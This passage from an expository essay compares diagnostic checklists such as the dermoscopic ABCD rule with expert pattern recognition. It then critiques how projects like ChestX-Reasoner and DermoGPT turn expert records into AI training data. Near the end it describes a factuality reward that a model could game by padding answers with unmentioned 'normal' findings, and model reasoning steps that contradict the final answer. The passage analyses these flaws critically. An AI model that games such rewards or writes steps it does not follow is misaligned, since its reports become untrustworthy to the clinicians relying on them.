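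These misses differ from satisfaction of search because, as *How did I miss that?* (2017) points out, an incidental finding may be the only abnormality in the image. Anyone who trains people to find nodules should therefore also test them on images with other abnormalities, or the training may seem more useful than it is. A list of findings can also be too narrow. Seven of the 20 students who used the checklist thought it was incomplete and might mislead a reader, much as the incomplete list of diagnoses misled students in Berlin.

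### Copying the way experts look

A learner can copy an expert's visible habit without gaining the skill that goes with it. Experts look at little of an X-ray because they know which parts matter, so a student who copied their low coverage would just see less. Similarly, radiologists may look in a more regular order because they know the anatomy well. If so, teaching students the order won't give them that knowledge.

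Waite and colleagues describe a study in which eye movements were a poor guide to skill. It compared radiologists, trainee radiologists and radiographers, the technicians who take X-rays and check their technical quality. The radiographers had more than ten years' experience, and their eye movements didn't differ significantly from the radiologists'. The trainees' eye movements did differ, but the trainees were more accurate than the radiographers. Anyone who ranked the groups by how closely their eye movements matched the radiologists' would have wrongly placed the radiographers above the trainees. Developers who train AI models on radiologists' gaze and reports could make the same mistake.

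An expert's gaze can still be useful if it shows where to look on a particular image, which a general search order can't do. *Viewing another person's eye movements improves identification of pulmonary nodules* reports experiments in which radiographers saw where someone else had searched the same X-ray. In *EYE-ECG*, Scherff, Kääb and colleagues (2024) developed a related lesson for heart tracings, where experts also often depart from the steps that students learn. The lesson pairs a video of a cardiologist's gaze with the cardiologist's commentary, so students learn both where the expert looked and what the expert was thinking.

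Kok and colleagues suggest using a systematic method to check a diagnosis rather than to search for abnormalities. This resembles Sibley's advice to birdwatchers. In one experiment with heart tracings, students did better when they trusted their sense that a tracing looked familiar but went through a list of features before giving a final answer. In a study of heart and lung diagnosis, checking with a list helped only if the doctor could examine the patient again. For a chest X-ray, readers would look freely, write down what they found, and then go through the list with the image still in front of them. They would need to look again at areas they had thought were normal, because checking only the abnormalities they had found would not reveal any they had missed.

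## Turning features into a score and a decision: skin cancer checklists

Radiologists who follow a reading order still decide for themselves what they have found. Some checklists for melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment-making cells, also include a rule for making the decision. The doctor scores several features of a dark spot on the skin, adds up the scores and compares the total with a cut-off, so a small disagreement over one feature can change what happens to the patient.

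Missing a melanoma and flagging a harmless spot both do harm. WVU Today's *WVU dermatologist develops app to help medical students spot skin cancer* (2018) reports ten-year survival above 90% for melanomas at the earliest stage and between 40% and 67% for those at the next. But harmless moles and other lookalikes far outnumber melanomas, so a rule that flags too many of them sends many healthy people to clinics.

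### Two rules called ABCD

Dermatologists use the name ABCD for two procedures. One is the public mnemonic, which stands for asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. According to *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*, doctors before the 1980s relied on gross signs such as bleeding, and an American team popularised the mnemonic so that doctors and the public would notice melanomas earlier. An E for "evolving" was added in 2004. People use the mnemonic only to judge which moles to worry about, and it has no scores or cut-off.

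The other procedure is for doctors with a *dermatoscope*, a hand-held, lighted lens that magnifies the skin about ten times. Oil or disinfectant makes the skin's outer layer more translucent, so the doctor can see patterns of pigment underneath. The dermoscopic ABCD rule changes what two of the letters mean. B now refers to how abruptly the pigment stops at the edge, and D stands for dermoscopic structures instead of diameter.

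Some skin cancer checklists are easily confused because they share a name, and evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does. *A Comparison of Skin Lesions' Diagnoses* calls the dermoscopic scoring method ABCDE and divides the lesion's edge into four segments, whereas the original rule uses eight. There are also two seven-point checklists, one from Glasgow for the naked eye and one for the dermatoscope.

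### Calculating the dermoscopic score

The doctor first has to rule out lesions that don't come from pigment cells, such as *seborrhoeic keratoses*, which are harmless growths that can look like melanomas. The tutorial *ABCD Rule* explains how to score the remaining lesions, which are moles and melanomas.

| Item | What the doctor counts | Points | Weight | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
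| Asymmetry (A) | Axes, out of two at right angles, across which the halves differ in shape, colour or structure | 0–2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Border (B) | Eighths of the edge where the pigment stops abruptly | 0–8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Colour (C) | White, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey, black | 1–6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Structures (D) | Network, structureless areas, branched streaks, dots, globules | 1–5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

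The score is 1.3A + 0.1B + 0.5C + 0.5D. A lesion that scores below 4.75 counts as benign. One that scores between 4.75 and 5.45 is suspicious, and the doctor should remove it or watch it closely. One that scores above 5.45 is probably a melanoma. Every score is a multiple of 0.1, so no lesion can score exactly 4.75 or 5.45.

Suppose a doctor examines a mole that is asymmetrical on one axis. The pigment stops abruptly in two of the eight segments, and the doctor counts three colours and three structures. The score is 1.3 + 0.2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5, which is in the benign range. A colleague agrees about everything except a faint blue-grey patch, which she counts as a fourth colour. Her score is 5.0, so she calls the mole suspicious. A third doctor counts the patch and adds dots as a fourth structure. Dots qualify only if more than two are clearly visible, and he thinks he can see three. His score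 is 5.5, so he reports a probable melanoma.

These doctors differ by one colour and one structure, yet their advice ranges from leaving the mole alone to cutting it out. Asymmetry has an even larger effect. If the first doctor had judged the mole asymmetrical on both axes, the score would have risen from 4.5 to 5.8, which is above the suspicious range. Border matters least. The score would range from 4.3 with no abrupt edge anywhere to 5.1 with an abrupt edge all the way round.

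Adding up points also lets a low score on one item offset high scores on others. A perfectly symmetrical lesion can't score above 5.45 unless it has at least ten of the eleven colours and structures.

### Where the weights and cut-offs came from

The rule's inventors started with 31 features recorded from 157 patients with known diagnoses and found that four were enough to classify more than 92% of the lesions. Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues (1994), in *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy*, then scored new lesions before surgeons removed them. Of 69 melanomas, 64 scored above 5.45 (93% sensitivity), and 93 of 103 benign moles scored below it (90% specificity). Doctors who diagnosed the lesions without the score correctly identified 58 of the melanomas and 89 of the moles. Most of these doctors also used a dermatoscope, so the comparison is a fairly good test of the score itself.

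The study found no melanoma scoring below 4.75, but it could easily have missed one. The doctors advised removal only for moles scoring 4.75 or higher. Lower-scoring moles entered the study only if the patient asked to have them removed, and pathologists never examined the rest.

Lowering the main cut-off from 5.45 to 4.75 would have caught the five missed melanomas. The benign moles averaged 4.27, with a standard deviation of 0.99. If their scores followed a bell curve, about three in ten would exceed 4.75, compared with the one in ten that actually exceeded 5.45. The right cut-off therefore depends on how many unnecessary removals are worth accepting to avoid one missed melanoma, and analyzing the features can't determine that.

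The dermoscopic seven-point checklist is simpler. The doctor looks for seven features, adds the points for those present, and suspects melanoma at a total of three or more. Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues later used odds ratios to measure how strongly each feature was associated with melanoma (*Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, 2003). An odds ratio of 9 means the odds of an observer reporting the feature were nine times as high for melanomas as for benign lesions.

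| Feature | Original points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 | 9.0 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 2 | 2.9 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 2 | 1.5 |
| Irregular streaks | 1 | 6.1 |
| Irregular pigmentation | 1 | 4.0 |
| Irregular dots or globules | 1 | 5.2 |
| Regression structures (signs that part of the lesion has faded) | 1 | 5.7 |

Two of the three features worth double points had weaker associations with melanoma than any of the others. This fits Dawes's finding that equal weights often do as well as carefully chosen ones, but it doesn't prove that the original weights were wrong. A feature's value can change when combined with others, and the vascular patterns were rarely visible in these lesions. DermNet's *Other algorithms for melanocytic lesions* notes that a 2011 revision gave every feature one point. The cut-off has to change with the weights, since a lesion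 with a veil and irregular streaks scores three under the original version and two under the revised one.

### Experts using four methods

Argenziano and colleagues got their figures from an online meeting in which 40 experienced dermatoscope users examined images of 108 lesions, all of which had looked doubtful enough to remove. The experts judged them with the ABCD rule, the seven-point checklist and the Menzies method, in which the observer looks for suspicious features in lesions that are neither symmetrical nor a single colour. They also used *pattern analysis*, in which the observer considers all the visible features together without a fixed scoring system. Pattern analysis still relies on named features, so it isn't pure gestalt recognition.

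With pattern analysis, the experts had 83.7% sensitivity and 83.4% specificity. The three scoring methods had similar sensitivity, but their specificity was 12 to 13 percentage points lower. If one lesion in ten were a melanoma, a diagnosis of melanoma would be correct about 36% of the time with pattern analysis and about 25% of the time with the other methods.

This comparison somewhat favoured pattern analysis, because 21 of the experts already preferred it, while nine preferred the ABCD rule and three the seven-point checklist. The experts also used every method on the same images, so an impression formed with one method could influence their judgments with the others.

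The researchers measured the experts' agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two people each call half the lesions melanoma, they would agree on about half by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on three-quarters.

| Part of the ABCD rule | Kappa between experts | Kappa for the same expert, asked twice | Effect of one point on the score |
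|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.3 |
| Border | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.1 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Structures | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Final diagnosis | 0.48 | 0.72 | |

The experts agreed least about the border, where disagreement does the least harm. But they also agreed poorly about colours and structures, the two items that changed the advice in the worked example. They were much more consistent with themselves than with each other, which suggests that many of them had settled on different definitions of the same feature rather than counting carelessly. Training might correct those differences.

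They agreed more on the diagnosis than on any of the items, which may seem odd because the opposite should happen near a cut-off. Doctors scoring the mole from the worked example might each have a one-in-four chance of counting a fourth colour and, independently, the same chance of counting a fourth structure. Two doctors would then agree on the colours 62.5% of the time and on the structures equally often, but they would put the mole in the same category only 46% of the time.

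Many lesions score far from the cut-offs, though, so an extra colour doesn't change the result. Less reassuringly, some experts may have decided first and then counted features in a way that fitted their decision. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and kappas for questions with different numbers of answers aren't strictly comparable.

The experts' decisions were also more cautious than their diagnoses. On average, they recommended removing 94.8% of the melanomas, although they had identified only 83.7% of them using pattern analysis. Doctors don't need to be sure a lesion is a melanoma to remove it. A score meant to give a decision has to include this caution, as the dermoscopic rule does with its suspicious range.

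A later online study had 130 participants, nearly all of whom regularly used a dermatoscope. It found that the criterion most strongly associated with melanoma was "marked architectural disorder", which is close to an overall impression even though it is a checklist item.

### Newly trained doctors

Experts might do well without a score because of their experience, so beginners should be a better test of simplified rules. *Pattern analysis, not simplified algorithms, is the most reliable method for teaching dermoscopy* (2003) reports on five trainee dermatologists in Florence who took a course and then judged 200 doubtful lesions, including 44 early melanomas. Their accuracy averaged 68.7% with pattern analysis, 56.1% with the ABCD rule and 53.4% with the seven-point checklist.

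The title is too strong for a study of five people, especially since the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Agreement was low with every method (kappas between 0.27 and 0.33), so the scoring rules didn't make the trainees noticeably more consistent.

Accuracy also gives a missed melanoma and a needless removal the same weight. The seven-point checklist had the lowest accuracy but the highest sensitivity, at 91.9%. Its specificity was 35.2%, so the trainees would have removed about 100 of the 156 benign lesions. A clinic that wanted to miss as few melanomas as possible might still choose the checklist, or might get a similar result by telling trainees who use pattern analysis to remove anything doubtful.

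### Teaching the public mnemonic to beginners

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh tested whether people without medical training can judge the features at all. They asked 33 people to rate 40 lesions from 0 to 10 for asymmetry, border irregularity and unevenness of colour. The median colour rating was 5.6 for melanomas and 3.9 for ordinary moles, but the ratings overlapped heavily. For one melanoma, the border ratings ran from 0.7 to 10. The researchers illustrated the scales with drawings instead of photographs so that people wouldn't learn what melanomas look like during the task.

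Robertson, McIntosh and colleagues (2013), at the same university, compared rules with exemplars in *Image Training, Using Random Images of Melanoma*. They showed each of 72 people 48 lesions, including 12 melanomas. A third had no help. Another third had a written description of the ABC criteria beside each picture, without D because the pictures weren't life-size. The rest could scroll through example pictures of 21 melanomas and 21 benign lesions. Accuracy was 53% without help and about 61% with either the criteria or the examples.

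A much larger online experiment by the Edinburgh group then varied the exemplars. Each of the 976 participants judged 30 lesions, 10 of which were melanomas.

| Help shown beside each lesion | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 57% | 57% |
| Written ABC criteria | 73% | 52% | 59% |
| ABC criteria and eight melanomas | 76% | 50% | 59% |
| Eight melanomas chosen by dermatologists | 72% | 54% | 60% |
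| Eight melanomas chosen from lay people's groupings | 72% | 48% | 56% |
| Eight melanomas and eight benign lesions, chosen by dermatologists | 71% | 63% | 66% |

Every kind of help helped people find more melanomas. Most kinds also led to more false alarms, although the increase with the ABC criteria alone was small enough to be chance. Only the people who saw both melanomas and benign lesions found more melanomas with fewer false alarms. They seem to have learned what to reject from the benign pictures, as people did from the "strangers" in Sargeant's aircraft exercises. But this group also saw twice as many pictures as the groups who saw only melanomas, and no group was given both benign pictures and the ABC criteria.

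The accuracy figures can mislead, because someone who called every lesion harmless would have scored 67%, slightly better than the best group, while missing every melanoma. In the experiment by Robertson and colleagues, the same strategy would have scored 75%.

Lacy and colleagues tested exemplars with far more practice. They randomly assigned 36 medical students in West Virginia, none of whom had done a dermatology placement, to an hour of training with either the ABCD rule or Skinder, an app that shows one lesion after another. The user swipes right for benign or left for malignant, and the app immediately shows whether the answer was correct. The dermatologist Michael Kolodney, who led the project, gives the scores in the interview *SKINDER App Teaches Intuitive Visual Diagnosis of Melanoma*. The app users improved from 75% to 86.3%, and the students who learned the rule improved from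 74.7% to 77.5%.

The app clearly worked better than the rule lesson, but its users also saw many more lesions, practised the same yes-or-no judgment that the test required, and learned about each mistake at once. Guessing and being corrected had also helped the wartime aircraft trainees. A fairer test would give both groups the app and teach only one of them the ABCD rules.

### Why the results on ABCD conflict

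One study seems to show that the public mnemonic works very well. In *Passive versus active educational interventions for nevus and melanoma classification*, Spadafora, Pampena and colleagues (2025) gave 336 people in Italy a booklet explaining ABCDE, and a dermatologist also went through it with about half of them. The share of "at risk" lesions that participants recognised rose from 71.2% to 86.4%.

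In this study, however, a lesion counted as at risk if it looked suspicious to dermatologists who applied the rules in the booklet. Only 9 of the 30 at-risk lesions were melanomas, and the other 21 were benign moles. The researchers also picked photographs in which the features were easy to see. So the study shows that people can learn to apply the rules as dermatologists do, but not that they became better at telling melanomas from moles. The reported figure also leaves out the lesions that were not at risk, where any extra false alarms would appear.

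The choice of lesions matters in the other studies too. ABCD is for telling melanomas from moles, and experts can restrict it to those because they recognise most other lesions first. At the online meeting, they correctly classified more than 95% of the lesions that came from pigment cells and more than 90% of those that didn't. The public can't do this reliably and will apply the mnemonic to anything dark. In the experiment by Robertson and colleagues, people without help recognised 67% of melanomas mixed with moles but only 50% of those mixed with seborrhoeic keratoses. We therefore can't use expert studies of moles and melanomas to predict how well the mnemonic works at home.

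Lessons on ABCD usually include photographs of melanomas, so students learn from examples as well as rules. In the Edinburgh experiments, ABC training without photographs had a modest benefit. Robertson and colleagues also describe an earlier trial of 255 people, in which training with photographs raised specificity, while written ABCD information lowered it and barely improved sensitivity.

Chance probably explains some of the remaining conflict. The ABC criteria appeared to raise specificity in the experiment with 72 people and lower it in the one with 976. The smaller experiment had only 24 people in each group, so the larger one deserves more weight.

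Finally, the same result can look good or bad depending on the measure. In the larger experiment, the ABC criteria raised sensitivity by 15 percentage points and lowered specificity by 5. People became somewhat better at separating the two kinds of lesion, but they also became more willing to say "melanoma". If 1 in 1,000 of the lesions people worry about is a melanoma, then among 10,000 lesions the criteria would lead people to find one or two more melanomas and raise about 500 more false alarms. With the paired exemplars, they would find about as many extra melanomas and reduce the false alarms by 600. People would probably say "melanoma" less often if they knew how rare it was, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off.

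### How dermatologists recognise a melanoma

The people who promoted ABCD knew it didn't describe how experts think. When they asked experienced doctors why a lesion was a melanoma, the answer was always "Because it looked like one," according to Robertson and colleagues.

*First prospective study of the recognition process of melanoma in dermatological practice* (2005) investigated this during ordinary clinics. 135 dermatologists recorded what they immediately noticed about 4,036 moles and melanomas that were about to be removed, and what they thought each one was. The perceptions that best predicted the dermatologists' opinions and the true diagnoses were the overall pattern, a recent change, and the *ugly duckling sign*, which means that a mole looks unlike the person's other moles. The ABCD features seemed to play little part.

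This is better evidence than asking experts to explain their methods, but it still depends on what they reported. A dermatologist who already suspects melanoma will naturally report that the overall pattern looks wrong, so part of the association may come from recording the same judgment twice. This double recording can't explain why the pattern also predicted the pathologist's diagnosis. The overall pattern may still consist of asymmetry, colour and other features that dermatologists notice together and don't separate.

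Most of the experiments with beginners couldn't test the ugly duckling sign, because they used a cropped photograph of a single lesion. Such a photograph can't show the patient's other moles or any recent change, which were two of the three things that helped dermatologists most. But it isn't certain that beginners could use them. Spadafora and colleagues' booklet also taught the ugly duckling sign, and participants afterwards recognised only 75% of the lesions that depended on it, compared with 88% of those that depended on ABCDE.

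Experts also compare a lesion with those they have seen before. In the experiments in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, trainee doctors and general practitioners were better at diagnosing a skin disorder if they had recently seen a similar-looking case. A different-looking case of the same disorder helped less, so being reminded of the disorder's name can't explain the whole effect. *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* estimates that similarity to a specific earlier case accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology, which leaves plenty of room for other kinds of reasoning, including rules.

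Starting with features can even make diagnosis worse. In one experiment, researchers gave clinicians a complete and accurate written list of the features in a photograph and asked for a diagnosis before showing them the photograph. Experienced clinicians who began with the list then diagnosed the photographs less accurately than colleagues who saw them first. A list doesn't show how prominent each feature is or how the features fit together, and clinicians may find it hard to abandon a diagnosis based on it.

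The best balance between rules and similarity may depend on experience. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2001) found that medical students improved when they relied on similarity to earlier cases, especially with atypical cases, while trainee doctors improved when they analysed the features. Many courses do the reverse and give beginners the rules. Each group may have benefited from the method it would otherwise have neglected. In later experiments, reported in *Teaching posttraining*, students given no instructions mostly analysed features.

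Those experiments also tested both methods together. Students were more accurate overall when they first judged a case by its resemblance to earlier ones and then applied the rules. Kulatunga-Moruzi found that applying the rules first may suppress the use of similarity. This supports using a checklist after the first impression, as Sibley recommends for birds and Kok and colleagues suggest for X-rays.

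### The case for keeping a checklist

*Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity in the naturalistic domain of skin* summarises earlier research as suggesting "low efficacy of explicit features and rules" in dermatology. That fairly describes how experts recognise lesions, but it doesn't settle whether checklists are useful, and defenders of checklists have usually made a more modest claim.

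One argument for checklists is that people remember them. A leaflet can't hold thousands of labelled lesions, but four letters may be enough to make someone show a mole to a doctor. The review *Melanoma in Primary Care* reports that courses for general practitioners still centre on ABCDE and the ugly duckling sign. However, labelled examples are now easier to provide, and a web page showing eight melanomas and eight harmless lesions is hardly more complicated than a description of ABC.

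Nachbar and colleagues argued that beginners can learn the four-part score easily and calculate it quickly, but struggle to learn the many features used in pattern analysis. The Florence trainees did at least as well with pattern analysis, which counts against this argument, but they had taken a full course. A doctor with only an afternoon to learn might do better with the score, though none of these studies tested that.

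The strongest argument for scoring is that other people can check a score. Two doctors who write "looks benign" and "looks like melanoma" have little to discuss, but if they write A=1, B=2, C=3, D=3 and A=1, B=2, C=4, D=3, they can return to the image and look for the fourth colour. A clinic can also compare its doctors' scores to see whether one doctor consistently sees more structures than the rest. Since experts are fairly consistent with themselves, agreeing on definitions could remove many of these differences. The online meeting moved towards this by refining its definitions after participants commented on them.

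A score is less useful if the doctor chose the diagnosis first and adjusted the counts to match. To guard against this, a clinic could have a second doctor score the features without knowing the first doctor's diagnosis. It could also ask doctors to record their first impression before scoring, and then check how often the score changes their minds.

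## Turning an expert's procedure into training data for an AI system

A dermatologist who fills in a scoring sheet records the features she saw. To train a model to write out such features before it names a disease, a developer needs thousands of these records, each with an image and a correct diagnosis. Experts seldom produce them. Radiologists write reports for other doctors, and dermatologists often write little more than a diagnosis, so developers have to build the missing steps from whatever records exist.

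The work usually has four stages. The developer first collects expert accounts, such as reports, textbook passages or recordings of eye movements. A language model then rewrites each account as a series of steps that ends in the answer. Next, the developer fine-tunes another model on these worked examples, and finally trains that model further with reinforcement learning.

### From an X-ray report to a worked example

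In *ChestX-Reasoner*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) turned radiologists' procedure for reading chest X-rays into training data. They began with questions whose answers they knew, such as whether an X-ray shows cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). For each question, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the correct answer and the radiologist's report. GPT-4o planned what to check, looked up each item in the report, and combined the results into a paragraph of reasoning that ended in the answer.

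If the radiologist hadn't mentioned an item, GPT-4o wrote that it was normal. Fan and colleagues assumed that radiologists don't leave abnormal findings out of their reports. But radiologists do miss abnormalities, and any they miss can be recorded as normal in a training step.

The researchers discarded any worked example whose steps didn't fully agree with the report, which left about 59,000 examples with roughly five steps each. Radiologists who reviewed a test set gave it average scores between 7.25 and 7.97 on a scale from −10 to 10.

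The radiologists supplied the findings, but GPT-4o chose what to check and in what order, and it already had the answer. In one example, the reasoning describes how doctors compare the width of the heart with the width of the chest, where a ratio above 0.5 suggests enlargement. It then infers that the ratio is probably above 0.5 because the heart looks mildly enlarged. Someone following the procedure would do the reverse, measuring the ratio to find out whether the heart was enlarged.

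In a worse example, the correct option lists five findings: a widened middle of the chest, an enlarged heart, a cloudy area in the lungs, fluid in the lungs, and a support device. The reasoning steps rule out the first four and confirm only the device (a catheter), but the final answer is still the option that lists all five. Comparing the steps with the report can't catch this error, because the conflict is between the steps and the answer. A model trained on many targets like this would learn to disregard its own steps.

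### What the training loss measures

Suppose a worked example has an image X, a question Q, step tokens s₁ … sₘ and answer tokens a₁ … aₙ. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L = − Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | X, Q, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) − Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | X, Q, s₁ … sₘ, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

The first sum covers the steps and the second covers the answer. Fan and colleagues write the two as an equivalent single sum over all the tokens. Because the loss measures only resemblance to the target text, it can fall a lot even if the model doesn't use the evidence mentioned in that text.

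One reason is that the model has the image as well as the steps when it predicts the answer. If it can recognise the disease directly from the image, it can give the answer a high probability while ignoring the steps.

A model can also predict the steps well without using the X-ray. Suppose that 5% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung and that the text always states whether there is one. A model that ignores the X-ray and always gives "no" a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.20 on that word (using natural logarithms). Identifying every case correctly would therefore lower the loss by only 0.20. If the writer also picks at random among four equally common phrasings, that choice adds 1.39 to the loss, however accurately the model interprets the X-ray. A low loss may therefore mainly show that the model has learned how such text usually reads, and it is weak evidence that the model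 can spot a rare finding.

Another problem is that GPT-4o knew the answer when it selected the features, so its selection depends on the answer. A model trained to predict this text will do better if it first guesses the answer from the image and then writes the features that usually accompany that answer. Its steps would then justify a choice it had already made, like the scores of a dermatologist who decides on a diagnosis before filling in the checklist.

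None of this proves that a particular model ignores its steps, but a developer has to test for that separately.

### Refining the model with rewards

After fine-tuning, Fan and colleagues had the model write eight responses to each question. A response could earn one point for following the required format and up to one for the answer. If the question came with a report, it could earn up to one more for *factuality*, the share of its stated findings that agree with the report. The training program subtracted the average of the eight scores from each score and divided the result by the scores' standard deviation. It then made responses that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

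Two responses that reach the same correct answer can therefore score differently. If half the findings in the first agree with the report and nine-tenths of those in the second do, the first scores 2.5 and the second 2.9, so training favours the second.

The factuality score has a loophole, though. If the model calls something normal and the report doesn't mention it, the score counts this as correct. A response with one right finding and one wrong one scores 0.5. Adding eight remarks that unmentioned things are normal raises the score to 0.9 without correcting the wrong finding, and nothing in the reward discourages this padding.

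### What ChestX-Reasoner gained

Fan and colleagues built ChestX-Reasoner from Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model that accepts images. Besides the worked examples, they trained it on 1.2 million questions that had answers but no worked steps. They scored each model's reasoning from 0 to 1 by averaging its factuality, the share of findings in the mined steps that it covered, and the share of its own findings that belonged in those steps. The original model scored 0.349, GPT-4o 0.472 and ChestX-Reasoner 0.531. ChestX-Reasoner's accuracy was also about 27 percentage points higher than the original model's.

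Some of the gain in reasoning is expected, because training directly rewarded factuality, one of the three scores. The comparison with CheXagent, an earlier chest X-ray model, is more informative because its overall accuracy was only about three points lower than ChestX-Reasoner's, while its reasoning score was close to zero. CheXagent was trained on 8.5 million examples, so training on many answers can apparently produce nearly the same accuracy without any readable steps.

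Fan and colleagues also trained models with parts of the programme removed. Reinforcement learning on answers alone gave 47.1% accuracy and a reasoning score of 0.343. Fine-tuning on the worked examples alone gave 56.6% and 0.423. Removing just the factuality reward from the full programme lowered the reasoning score only slightly, from 0.525 to 0.512.

Fan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on answers alone made the model overfit to answer patterns and lose its ability to reason, but they give no figures for this comparison. So we can't tell how much of the gain in accuracy came from the worked examples and how much from 1.2 million extra questions about chest X-rays.

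DiagCoT, another system built from X-ray reports, has a similar sequence of stages. In *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning*, Luo, He and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to write reports, then fine-tuned it on reasoning that other models had generated and checked, and finally used reinforcement learning. Skipping the reasoning stage made the model's wording less similar to the radiologists'. Similar wording is a weak test of diagnosis, because "no effusion" and "small effusion" share most of their words. The diagnostic results are also unclear: on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the paper gives 0.76 in its abstract and 0.628 in its results.

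### Training on lesion features

In *DermoGPT*, Ru, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to skin disease, where experts leave even less text. They combined 14 public collections into a set of 211,243 images and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing descriptions. For each image, Gemini described the lesion, recorded its features in a fixed vocabulary, and then wrote reasoning that led from the features to the diagnosis. The vocabulary was the seven-point checklist for dermoscopic images and a list of 48 terms, such as "plaque" and "scale", for ordinary photographs.

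Gemini received the confirmed diagnosis first and was then told to explain how the image led to it. One photograph was labeled "Warts Molluscum and other Viral Infections". Gemini described clustered sores and crusts, which it considered highly characteristic of a virus such as herpes, and noted that warts and molluscum look different. It then argued that these features supported the label, because herpes is one of the "other" viral infections. A doctor would probably just have suspected herpes, since nobody would arrive at that filing category by looking at the skin.

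Ru and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on about 646,000 examples, including descriptions, reasoning and plain diagnosis questions. They then used reinforcement learning with rewards for the diagnosis, the features and the format. All scores below are out of 100.

| Task | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, familiar collections | 52.4 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 83.2 |
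| Diagnosis, new collections | 54.3 | 64.2 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Describing features | 45.4 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 81.9 |
| Reasoning | 50.5 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 80.3 |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and the model's advantage shrank on images from new collections, where the dermatologists did at least as well as they had on familiar ones. The model was also much better at choosing a diagnosis than at describing a lesion. When picking one of four diagnoses for a familiar kind of image, it was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the dermatologists. On free descriptions of the lesion, it scored 43.9 and they scored 73.4. Because its descriptions were so much worse than theirs, the model probably did not rely on them to reach its more accurate diagnoses.

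The description and reasoning scores need some caution because another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, awarded them. It compared each response with a reference text that dermatologists had corrected, but it didn't see the image. A closely related model wrote the training text, so familiar phrasing may have raised DermoGPT's scores somewhat.

Ru and colleagues tested the feature reward by removing it. Every version in this table started from the same fine-tuned model.

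| Version | Features in the fixed vocabulary, with a description | Features, reasoning and diagnosis together |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.1 | 63.3 |
| Rewards for answer and format only | 41.2 | 59.9 |
| All rewards except the one for features | 48.1 | 65.3 |
| All rewards | 59.3 | 65.5 |

The feature reward added 11 points to the first score and almost nothing to the second, so the model learned to report features much more accurately with little effect on its diagnoses. The features may play little part in those diagnoses, or the second score may be too coarse to show a change. Better feature reports would still help a doctor check the model's work. The experiment can't show what the written features contributed to fine-tuning, because no version of the model learned from the same images without them.

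In *Skin-R1*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller source, 399 pages on skin tumours in a dermatology textbook. They extracted 220 cases, each with a picture, an explanation and a diagnosis, as well as a map of which diseases doctors confuse and a hierarchy of diagnoses. A typical rule was that a rough surface and a "stuck-on" appearance indicate a seborrhoeic keratosis.

They turned this material into 2,020 worked examples. Some explain why a lesion is not one of the diseases it resembles, much as Gibson's outline contrasted similar aircraft.

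Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these examples. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using rewards for the answer and the format, on about 26,500 images that had diagnoses but no explanations. To test the effect of the worked examples, they also ran the reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning on them.

| Version | Accuracy, familiar collections | Accuracy, new collections |
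|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.7% | 50.3% |
| Worked examples only | 47.4% | 51.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 71.7% |

This is the most direct test of a procedural stage in any of these projects, and the result is encouraging. The worked examples did little by themselves but seem to have made the later training more effective, especially on new collections.

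The gain on new collections was uneven. Two of the five collections account for most of it, with accuracy rising from 42% to 68% on one and from 37% to 67% on the other. On a collection of monkeypox and similar rashes, accuracy was lower with the worked examples (65%) than without them (76%). Such scores can change a lot when a model becomes slightly more or less likely to choose a common answer. An untrained model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 88% on one of the new collections but averaged 26% on the familiar ones.

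Besides the steps, the worked examples contained new pictures, disease names and relationships between diseases, and they taught the model the answer format. The original model failed to answer in the strict format about 30% of the time, compared with 2% after fine-tuning. To isolate the effect of the steps, a developer would need to fine-tune another copy of the original model on the same pictures and diagnoses, in the same format, with the explanations removed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they checked the correctness and faithfulness of the written reasoning only informally, by reading examples.

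### Training on where radiologists look

Reports and textbooks don't record where an expert looked. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, tried to add this information with a model called Gaze-X. They used 3,032 recordings of five radiologists who dictated their findings on chest X-rays while a device tracked their eyes. Each time a radiologist mentioned an abnormality, the researchers drew boxes around the places where the radiologist's gaze had concentrated in the previous two and a half seconds. They then made short videos showing these boxes appearing on the X-ray in order.

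Lee and colleagues first trained Gaze-X, a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, to locate the boxes for a named finding, reproduce the sequence of boxes, and put shuffled video frames back in order. They then trained it for practical tasks such as writing reports.

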